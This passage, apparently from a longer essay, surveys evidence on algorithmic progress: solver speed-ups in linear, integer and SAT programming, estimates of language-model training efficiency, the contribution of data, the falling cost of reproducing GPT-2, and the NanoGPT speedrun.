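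AI may also have been used too little to explain much of the growth in 2025. *The Economist*, in an article The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reports that the share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made people 25% more productive in those hours, this rise would add about 0.4% to output per hour, which is noticeable but well short of the 1.3-point gap between Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025 and the ten-year average. The gain in those hours could also be smaller than 25%, because even among software developers, who use AI heavily, Demirer and colleagues found a much larger increase in code than in finished releases.

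The case for software in general is stronger. Bontadini and colleagues report that making and using software accounts for about half of US labour productivity growth and about half of its acceleration since 2017. Industries that produce software make up about 6% of the economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so generative AI can't have started this acceleration, though it may have helped to prolong it.

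## Solvers and other classical algorithms

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Algorithms are purely mathematical, so if any part of information technology can escape material limits, they should. Researchers can also separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware by running old and new programs on the same computer. They have done this most often for solvers, programs that find the best plan for tasks such as running a refinery or scheduling airline crews.

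### What a solver does

Suppose a workshop has 24 days of carpentry and six days of painting available. A wardrobe takes six days of carpentry and one of painting, and earns $500. A desk takes four days of carpentry and two of painting, and earns $400. Linear programming finds the most profitable plan when profit and the resources used are proportional to the quantities made, as they are here. On a chart of possible plans, the limits are straight lines, and a best plan lies at a corner where they meet. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Barrier algorithms, which became practical after 1984, approach the best plan through the interior of the permitted area.

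The best plan is 3 wardrobes and 1.5 desks, for $2,100. But nobody buys half a desk. In integer programming, some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Solvers use a method called branch and bound:

1. Ignore the whole-number rule and solve the linear problem. No real plan can earn more than the resulting $2,100.
2. Split the problem in two. With at most one desk, the best plan is 3⅓ wardrobes and one desk, for $2,067. With at least two desks, it is two wardrobes and two desks, for $1,800.
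3. Split the $2,067 branch again. With at most three wardrobes, the best plan is three wardrobes and one desk, for $1,900. With at least four, it is four wardrobes and no desk, for $2,000.
4. Stop, because no remaining branch can beat $2,000.

Rounding the first answer down would have given only $1,900. Real problems can have thousands of decisions, and just 50 yes-or-no decisions allow about a million billion plans. To limit branching, solvers therefore simplify the problem beforehand and add constraints, known as cutting planes, that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones.

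### Gains that multiply

The simplex algorithm still had much room to improve in the mid-1980s, although specialists generally believed it had little, according to Bixby (2012) in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*. A new method by Narendra Karmarkar revived interest in the field in 1984, and developers improved both simplex programs and the new barrier programs. Bixby found that between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times as fast on the same machine, while machines became about 1,600 times as fast.

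The two gains multiply because one reduces the work and the other reduces the time each piece of work takes. The combined speedup is 3,300 × 1,600, or 5.28 million. A calculation that took 61 days in 1988 would have taken one second in 2004.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues repeated the exercise for a later period in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). They ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and used the fastest program of each generation for each problem. To measure the hardware's contribution separately, they ran an old program on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern machine.

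| Problem | Period | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Combined gain | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 5,280,000 | 66% |
| Linear (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 180 | 12% |
| Integer (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 22% |

An integer problem that took 1,000 seconds in 2001 would take 50 seconds with the old solver on the new computer, and one second with both the new solver and the new computer.

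Progress in linear programming slowed sharply. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004. Koch and colleagues still found a ninefold gain, but some of it comes from hardware. The modern computer they used has eight processor cores, most of the old programs could use only one, and they count the ability to use the others as progress in software.

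Future gains from hardware and algorithms may not multiply as neatly. The extra cores on newer chips let a solver examine many branches at the same time, but most new ideas in integer programming reduce the number of branches. If a solver can settle a problem without branching, extra cores help little. Koch and colleagues point out that hardware and algorithms supported each other better in the past.

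### How a gain becomes 68-fold or 29,000-fold

Average speed-ups for integer programming depend heavily on the method of calculation. In 2007 Bixby ran 12 versions of the solver CPLEX, released since 1991, on 1,892 real problems. He compared each version with the one before it and multiplied the gains, which gave a factor of more than 29,000. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) estimates a factor of 780,000 for 1991–2015.

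But Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the first and last versions in Bixby's test, which found a gain of only 68-fold on a similar set of problems. Both tests stopped a program after 30,000 seconds. The direct comparison understates the gain, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems and each failure counted as 30,000 seconds, even if the program would have needed much longer. The time limit affects Bixby's chain of comparisons less, but each comparison averages over a different set of problems, so their product doesn't measure the gain on any particular set. Bixby also had an interest in the result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that he was chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers.

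Koch and colleagues show that they could have obtained almost any speedup by counting unsolved problems as taking the full time limit and then changing that limit. A one-hour limit would have given a 37-fold gain, and a 24-hour limit a 335-fold gain. So they calculated the 50-fold gain only from problems that both generations of solvers could solve, and reported the others separately. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

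The gains also varied widely around the average. Moving from the old solver on the old computer to the new solver on the new one cut the solution time for one problem from 198 seconds to 3.5, a 57-fold gain. For another, the time fell from 32 hours to 2.67 seconds, a gain of almost 44,000-fold, because the new solver needed no branching, while the old one had examined 28,354 branches.

### Old solvers on new computers

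A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formula "A or B, and not A, and not B" cannot, because the first condition requires at least one of A and B to be true, while the other two require both to be false. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations of true and false values. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have guessed a variable's value, followed the consequences and, on reaching a contradiction, recorded a new rule that prevents the same mistake elsewhere in the search.

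In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared advances in software with advances in hardware. They ran three new solvers on a computer from 1999 and three old solvers on a computer from 2019, giving each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
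| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The teams tied at 124 if one counts every problem that at least one of a team's solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

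New hardware helped the new solvers much more than the old ones, raising their average by about 97 problems, compared with about 27. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, did worse on the 1999 computer than siege did on the modern one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. Part of what looks like progress in software therefore depends on progress in hardware, and the gains in the contest can't be divided exactly between the two.

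The choice of problems matters here too. Fichte and colleagues had to exclude very large modern problems because the old computer could not have handled them, which probably favoured the old solvers. But developers had often used the chosen collection to tune newer solvers, which may have favoured the new ones.

Specialists disagree about whether SAT solvers are still making important progress. Biere, who develops such solvers, quotes colleagues who see no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. In response, he compares 25 competition winners on the same hardware and concludes that solvers keep getting faster. Both views can be correct, because small improvements can add up to a large gain without any breakthrough.

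### Algorithms from textbooks

Solvers became a popular example because they had improved so much. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that this conclusion rested on linear solvers alone. They collected 113 algorithm families, each containing all the methods for one problem, from 57 textbooks and traced their history through more than 1,100 research papers.

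Their measure is how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. Suppose one method takes *n*² steps for *n* items and a better one takes *n* × log₂ *n*. For 1,000 items the better method saves a factor of about 100, and for a million items about 50,000. The rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Improvement of the median family per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
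|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a far better algorithm replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size. Such progress comes in rare jumps, and the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Progress has also slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved about a third of the families then known.

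These figures cover only exact methods and worst cases. Cutting planes, for example, can make typical integer problems far easier to solve without improving the worst case. A family can therefore show no improvement in these figures even though its users have seen large gains. The sample isn't random either, since textbook authors may prefer problems with a good solution.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, instead looked at practical performance in SAT solving, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She found that algorithms had typically contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. Integer solvers roughly doubled in speed each year, whereas SAT solvers in competitions improved by only 5–15% a year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and hardware may explain around half of that gain.

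The domains with the most impressive gains are also the most likely to have been selected for their progress. Grace warns that the physics examples come from a report arguing for more funding, and that integer programming attracted attention because it had progressed. In factoring, the record for the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set a record rose roughly 10,000-fold after 1990, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from better methods.

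### A ceiling made of mathematics

Sherry and Thompson suggest that some families stopped improving because their algorithms were already as good as possible. Sorting is a case where a short calculation shows this. Suppose a program may learn about the order of a list only by comparing two items at a time:

1. A list of *n* different items can be in *n*! orders, where *n*! is the product 1 × 2 × … × *n*.
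2. Each comparison has two possible answers, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders.
3. The program must distinguish all *n*! orders, so 2^*k* must be at least *n*!, and *k* must be at least log₂(*n*!).

Five items have 120 possible orders. Six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 of them, so any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. For *n* items, the lower bound is log₂(*n*!), which is about 18.5 million comparisons for a million items.

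Sorting a list of one million items by comparing every pair would take about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, splits the list in half repeatedly and then merges the sorted halves. It needs at most 18.95 million comparisons, about 26,000 times fewer. That is within 3% of the theoretical minimum, so for 80 years researchers have had almost nothing left to gain by this measure, and even an arbitrarily intelligent AI system could not do much better.

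In terms of proposition 1, algorithms face mathematical limits but not physical ones. These limits apply to an exactly stated problem, however, and programmers can sometimes change the problem. For example, a program can sort whole numbers in a small range by counting how often each one occurs, so the bound on sorting by comparisons doesn't apply. An approximate answer may also be enough. For many important problems, including SAT, nobody knows how close the best existing method is to the limit.

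### Where the improvements came from

Solvers help to build other solvers. An integer solver has to solve a linear problem for every branch it examines, so it benefits directly from a faster linear solver. Bixby reports that one version of CPLEX solved integer problems nearly 5.5 times as fast as the version before it, mainly because its linear algorithm had matured. CPLEX also let other programs call its linear solver as a component, which made it easier for researchers to try new ideas. Chip companies use SAT solvers to verify their designs, so solvers also help indirectly, by contributing to the hardware that later solvers run on.

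A faster linear solver gives integer solvers a one-time gain, much as a compiler gains only once from compiling itself, and people still have to think of the next cutting plane. The linear solver can also become the bottleneck. Bixby estimated in 2012 that about 2% of real integer problems stayed unsolved because the linear problems inside them were too hard.

The largest single gain in Bixby's integer tests came in 1998, when a new version of CPLEX was more than ten times as fast as the one before. Much of this gain depended on people, as the developers had systematically added ideas from some 30 years of published theory that commercial programs had mostly ignored. Because the gain reflects decades of earlier research, dividing it by the research effort of 1998 alone would greatly exaggerate that year's productivity.

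Faster machines also helped. In the 1960s a leading integer solver had only tape storage, which forced it to follow each branch to the end before trying another. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that progress in algorithms generally depends on hardware, because good ideas are plentiful but researchers can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. That would explain why Grace found gains of similar size from algorithms and hardware. It also fits the recent use of graphics processors to solve linear programs, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as a source of continuing progress.

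The 1998 jump fits the claim less well. Researchers had already shown in the 1980s, by modifying commercial solvers, that some of the neglected ideas worked on real problems, so hardware doesn't explain why commercial programs went without them for another decade.

Testing solvers takes a lot of computing. With 12 versions, 1,892 problems and a limit of 30,000 seconds, Bixby's experiment could have taken almost 22 years on a single machine, so he used many. It also required a library of problems that he had collected from companies and universities over nearly 20 years. SAT researchers agreed on a common file format in 1993 and have held regular competitions since 2002. In 2025 the SAT Competition tested 26 sequential solvers and eight parallel ones. Developers can use shared problems to see quickly whether a change works, but they may also be tempted to tune their programs to those problems.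 Koch and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning may have inflated their results.

These studies don't measure research effort. Grace wanted to compare progress with the effort behind it but found that effort too hard to measure, partly because developers also use ideas from a wider community. The rates of improvement alone therefore can't test proposition 3.

Progress shows one sign of getting harder. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ones did, although solvers still improve significantly with every release. If an idea once made every problem 20% faster to solve, and a similar idea now does so for only one problem in ten, developers need ten such ideas for the same average gain.

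## The training efficiency of neural networks

A neural network is a program that works with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its errors and changing the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the error, known as the loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Researchers who compare solvers have to run old and new programs on the same machine, but with neural networks they can count arithmetic operations instead, which excludes hardware speed from the comparison.

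### Two ways of measuring efficiency

The simpler way is to fix a level of performance and find how much training compute successive methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training compute, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Part of the saving came from fewer passes through the training images and part from fewer operations per image. The figure depends on how wasteful AlexNet's original training was. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold.

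In *Algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, objects that the result depends on the chosen level of performance. Old methods can reach an easy level with a little more computing, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain everything. Epoch AI instead fitted a formula to many image-recognition models and found that the computing needed to reach a given level halved every nine months.

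Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time, so that a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add together. If new methods double the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, the computing needed for a given loss halves every 8 months.

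"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell. It estimates a halving time of 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means training efficiency grew about 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to 3. Growth in computing power contributed more to the improvement of language models than better algorithms did.

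The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same capability. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

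### From 3 to 60 times a year

Loss on a fixed text is a narrow measure, and most tests of a model's abilities become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They related it to computing with a second formula:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more computing with unchanged methods, and b reflects the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation contains models of different sizes trained in the same way. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

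That estimate of k rests on only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, but the third gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year.

Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used an index that averages ten tests and, for each score, drew a trend line through the models that had reached that score with less computation than any earlier model. Depending on the score, the computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and almost 30,000 a year. The median was 16, and an average with weights he chose himself was about 60.

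The steepest line starts with Grok 3, whose score Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less computing. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week; Grok 3's developer had used more computing than necessary. But when Scher left out Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell only to 44 and the median did not change. He also compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released 7.5 months apart. The newer one was better and took about a tenth of the computing to train, an efficiency gain of roughly 40 times a year. Overall, he estimates a gain of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

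Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives a best guess that training efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes a lower figure, a factor of 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pooled four estimates. It found that the training-based rate for language models is about a factor of 3 a year, which matches the rate derived from the falling price of using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

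| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, many tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
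| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

### Catching up and leading

Scher's figure is so high partly because he measured how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less computing once somebody has reached it, rather than how much algorithms improve the most advanced models. Measuring the latter would require knowing how far the old methods would have got with today's computing, and nobody has funded that experiment.

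Developers who follow a leader know that the goal is possible, and they can learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated while using 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute that went into the large model. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate excludes the distilled models they could identify. Scher included distilled models, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

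Distillation is therefore a feedback loop, but it mainly helps companies that are behind, because the company with the best model cannot distil a better one from it in the same way. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* shows how much progress at the frontier can differ from progress behind it. In its data, the computing needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers reduced computing needs only 7.5-fold. At the frontier, most of the progress came from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute.

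The estimates also cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and to reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10-fold on some tests, but these models use more computing for every answer. The newer Alibaba model in Scher's comparison took less computing to train but more to run, because it wrote much longer answers. A measure of training compute alone counts the savings in training as progress but leaves out the extra computing needed to run the model.

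Tests can also inflate the measured rate, because developers train models for the tests that buyers look at. Scher's index gives weight to tasks such as using software tools. Hardly anyone trained models for these tasks in 2023, so the older models score badly on the index.

None of these rates shows whether progress in efficiency is accelerating. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the growth rate of *capability* and found that it had roughly doubled around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. But their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

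### Gains that grow with scale

If training efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. In its review, Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models have a similar basic design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions by retraining models with and without them.

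Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of them had raised training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type that dominated before transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can relate any two words directly. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for other changes, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. They had set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain, a figure they took from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper.

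They found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the computing budgets of 2017, the gap would have been about 77-fold. An old and a modern transformer, by contrast, differed by about the same factor at every size.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a new method saves 10% of the old method's computing at a small scale, or a factor of 1.1, and the factor doubles whenever the budget grows tenfold:

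| Budget with the new method (operations) | Needed with the old method | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 18-fold |
| 10²² | 7.0 × 10²³ | 70-fold |

A researcher who tests this method on a small model might decide it is not worth using. A company whose budget quadruples every year would see the saving grow by 52% a year without inventing anything else. If its budget stopped growing, the saving would stop growing too, and a study that plots efficiency against time would find that algorithmic progress had stopped.

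Training budgets have in fact grown at about this pace. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1 times a year for notable models, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models. Extending their results to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, the last column divides them on a logarithmic scale:

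| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The gain in the second row also depends on scale. Under a 2020 rule, developers would spend a growing budget mainly on larger models. Under a 2022 correction, they would increase model size and the amount of text equally fast. The two rules agree for small models but differ more as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it, and they note that nobody knows how many developers had followed the first rule.

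The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. One example is a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers of the same size. Rapid progress measured against an LSTM therefore doesn't show that next year's methods will improve on this year's.

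Epoch AI points out that the estimate extrapolates from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ operations to the budgets of 2023, which were around 10²², some 100,000 times as large. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25%. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning large ones. The study ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models.

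Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* considers DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million hours of graphics processor time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful processors. The most valuable of DeepSeek's innovations work best at large scale. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that algorithms improved by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay the same.

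### Better algorithms or better data

In the studies so far, "algorithmic" progress mostly means any improvement that growth in computing doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of this remainder comes from better training data. His main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. He says the two have practically the same architecture and training method, but Qwen3 is so much better that matching it with Llama 2's data would have taken vastly more computing.

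Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Other models wrote much of this material, which resembles the tests that people use to compare models. Millidge compares this to parents preparing a child for one exam from birth. He adds that AI companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions and example answers, and that two suppliers of such data each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admits he offers little detailed evidence, and proposes settling the question by training both old and new designs on both old and new data with the same amount of computing.

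In September 2026, Patel and Han reported such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested the results on ten fairly easy question sets. From the first year to the last, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two.

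This supports Millidge for small models. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think that compute savings understate the value of the better designs, which mainly kept the training of very large models from breaking down. Most of their text collections were selected from the same web archive, and developers can gain only a limited amount by selecting.

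Millidge and Gundlach can both be right, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a text. Better data improves that loss less than it improves exam scores, so their measurements were unlikely to show a large effect of the kind Millidge describes. In its review, Epoch AI thinks that both data and scale matter, and that data better explains why models kept improving in the preceding year although training compute had grown little.

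### Research, experiments and earlier models

Some of the gain in training efficiency came from using models to help train other models. The newest text collection in Patel and Han's experiment was built with a classifier, a small model trained to predict which pages would improve a language model. Synthetic data and distillation use existing models even more directly. But no study has measured how much of the total gain came from these methods.

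The outside inputs grew rapidly over the same period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a growth rate of 110% a year for the number of software researchers. These researchers also needed computing power for experiments, because small tests are unreliable. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the opposite mistake is just as likely, and a laboratory that ran no large experiments would reject some of its best ideas because they look bad at small scale.

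Ho and colleagues' formula treats all of this improvement as a function of time, so it can't separate what came from earlier algorithms from what came from additional researchers and experiments. Separating them would require internal records from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include how fast efficiency is growing within these companies and how the companies divide their research budgets between people, data and computing.

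## The cost of reproducing GPT-2 and the cost of the frontier

The easiest way to test Proposition 4, that each advance lowers the cost of making the next, is to track the cost of making the same thing as methods and machines improve. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, suits this test because programmers keep training copies of it and publishing what they paid. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and its smallest has 124 million.

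OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors. At the rental price of the time, $8 an hour each, that cost about $43,000, according to Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. The training took 3.04 hours on one rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors and cost about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (600^(1/7) = 2.5).

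| Date | Who trained the model | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy | 24 | $672 |
| October 2024 | Speedrun contestants | about 10 | $233 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | 12 | about $290 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy | 3.04 | $73 |
| March 2026 | Karpathy's project | 1.65 | about $40 |

Figures marked "about" assume the machine rents for $24 an hour. The $672 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the 12-hour run from Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. The March figure is less certain because its source is RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects automatically. The two 2024 runs had an easier target, since they matched GPT-2 on a single test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

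### Cheaper machines and better methods

Gundlach divides the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024 into three parts. He starts from $50,000, the upper end of his range for the original cost:

1. A dollar bought about 11 times as much computing on an H100 in 2024 as on a TPU v3 in 2019, which brings the cost down to about $4,500.
2. Karpathy needed about a third as many operations, because he used better text and OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times over. This leaves about $1,500.
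3. Karpathy paid only $672, so a factor of about 2.25 remains. Gundlach attributes it to software that keeps the processors busier.

The third factor is the least reliable because it absorbs the errors in the other two. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes through the text could each be wrong by a factor of four. His figure for the H100's speed also assumes a shortcut for matrices with many zeros, which ordinary training doesn't use. Without it, the hardware gain is about half as large, and the third, unexplained factor rises to about 4.5.

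After 2024, the effects of cheaper computing and better methods are easier to separate because Karpathy kept using eight H100s. Better methods cut his training time 7.9-fold, from 24 hours to 3.04, while the rent fell only from $28 to $24 an hour. Over all seven years, cheaper computing reduced the cost by a factor of about 13, or 1.4-fold a year, and better methods reduced it by a factor of about 46, or 1.7-fold a year. With the lower figure for the H100, methods improved about 1.9-fold a year.

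Cunningham and colleagues use a similar figure for the same period, a 700-fold fall, but theirs is for the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, and they credit all of it to better algorithms. That is again about 2.5-fold a year (700^(1/7) = 2.5). METR (2026) traces a 707-fold estimate to Parker Whitfill, who held the hardware fixed, and contrasts it with Gundlach's estimate of about 75-fold. Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the number of operations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. They disagree about how much better software now uses the same processor, which must account for a factor of about 20 in Whitfill's estimate and only 2 or 3 in Gundlach's. If Whitfill's figure applied to Karpathy's runs, the cost should have fallen several thousand-fold with cheaper hardware included, but it fell 600-fold.

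### The speedrun

Much of the recent progress came from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs to a loss of 3.28 on web text held back from training. At that loss, the model assigns the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Under the rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's web page from early 2025, contestants may change the network and the training method but not the stream of text, and they must repeat their runs enough times to show that the result was not luck.

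| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's published code |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Newer network design |
| 7 | October 2024 | 12.0 | New version of the PyTorch library |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a tool in PyTorch |
| 19 | January 2025 | 3.14 | Less precise arithmetic in the last layer |
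| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes since record 19 |

An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. The usual optimisers make changes that are strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, whereas the Muon optimiser makes them about equally strong in all directions. Calculating such changes exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates them with five rounds of matrix multiplication. By its developers' figures, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text, and training on that text takes less than 2% longer.

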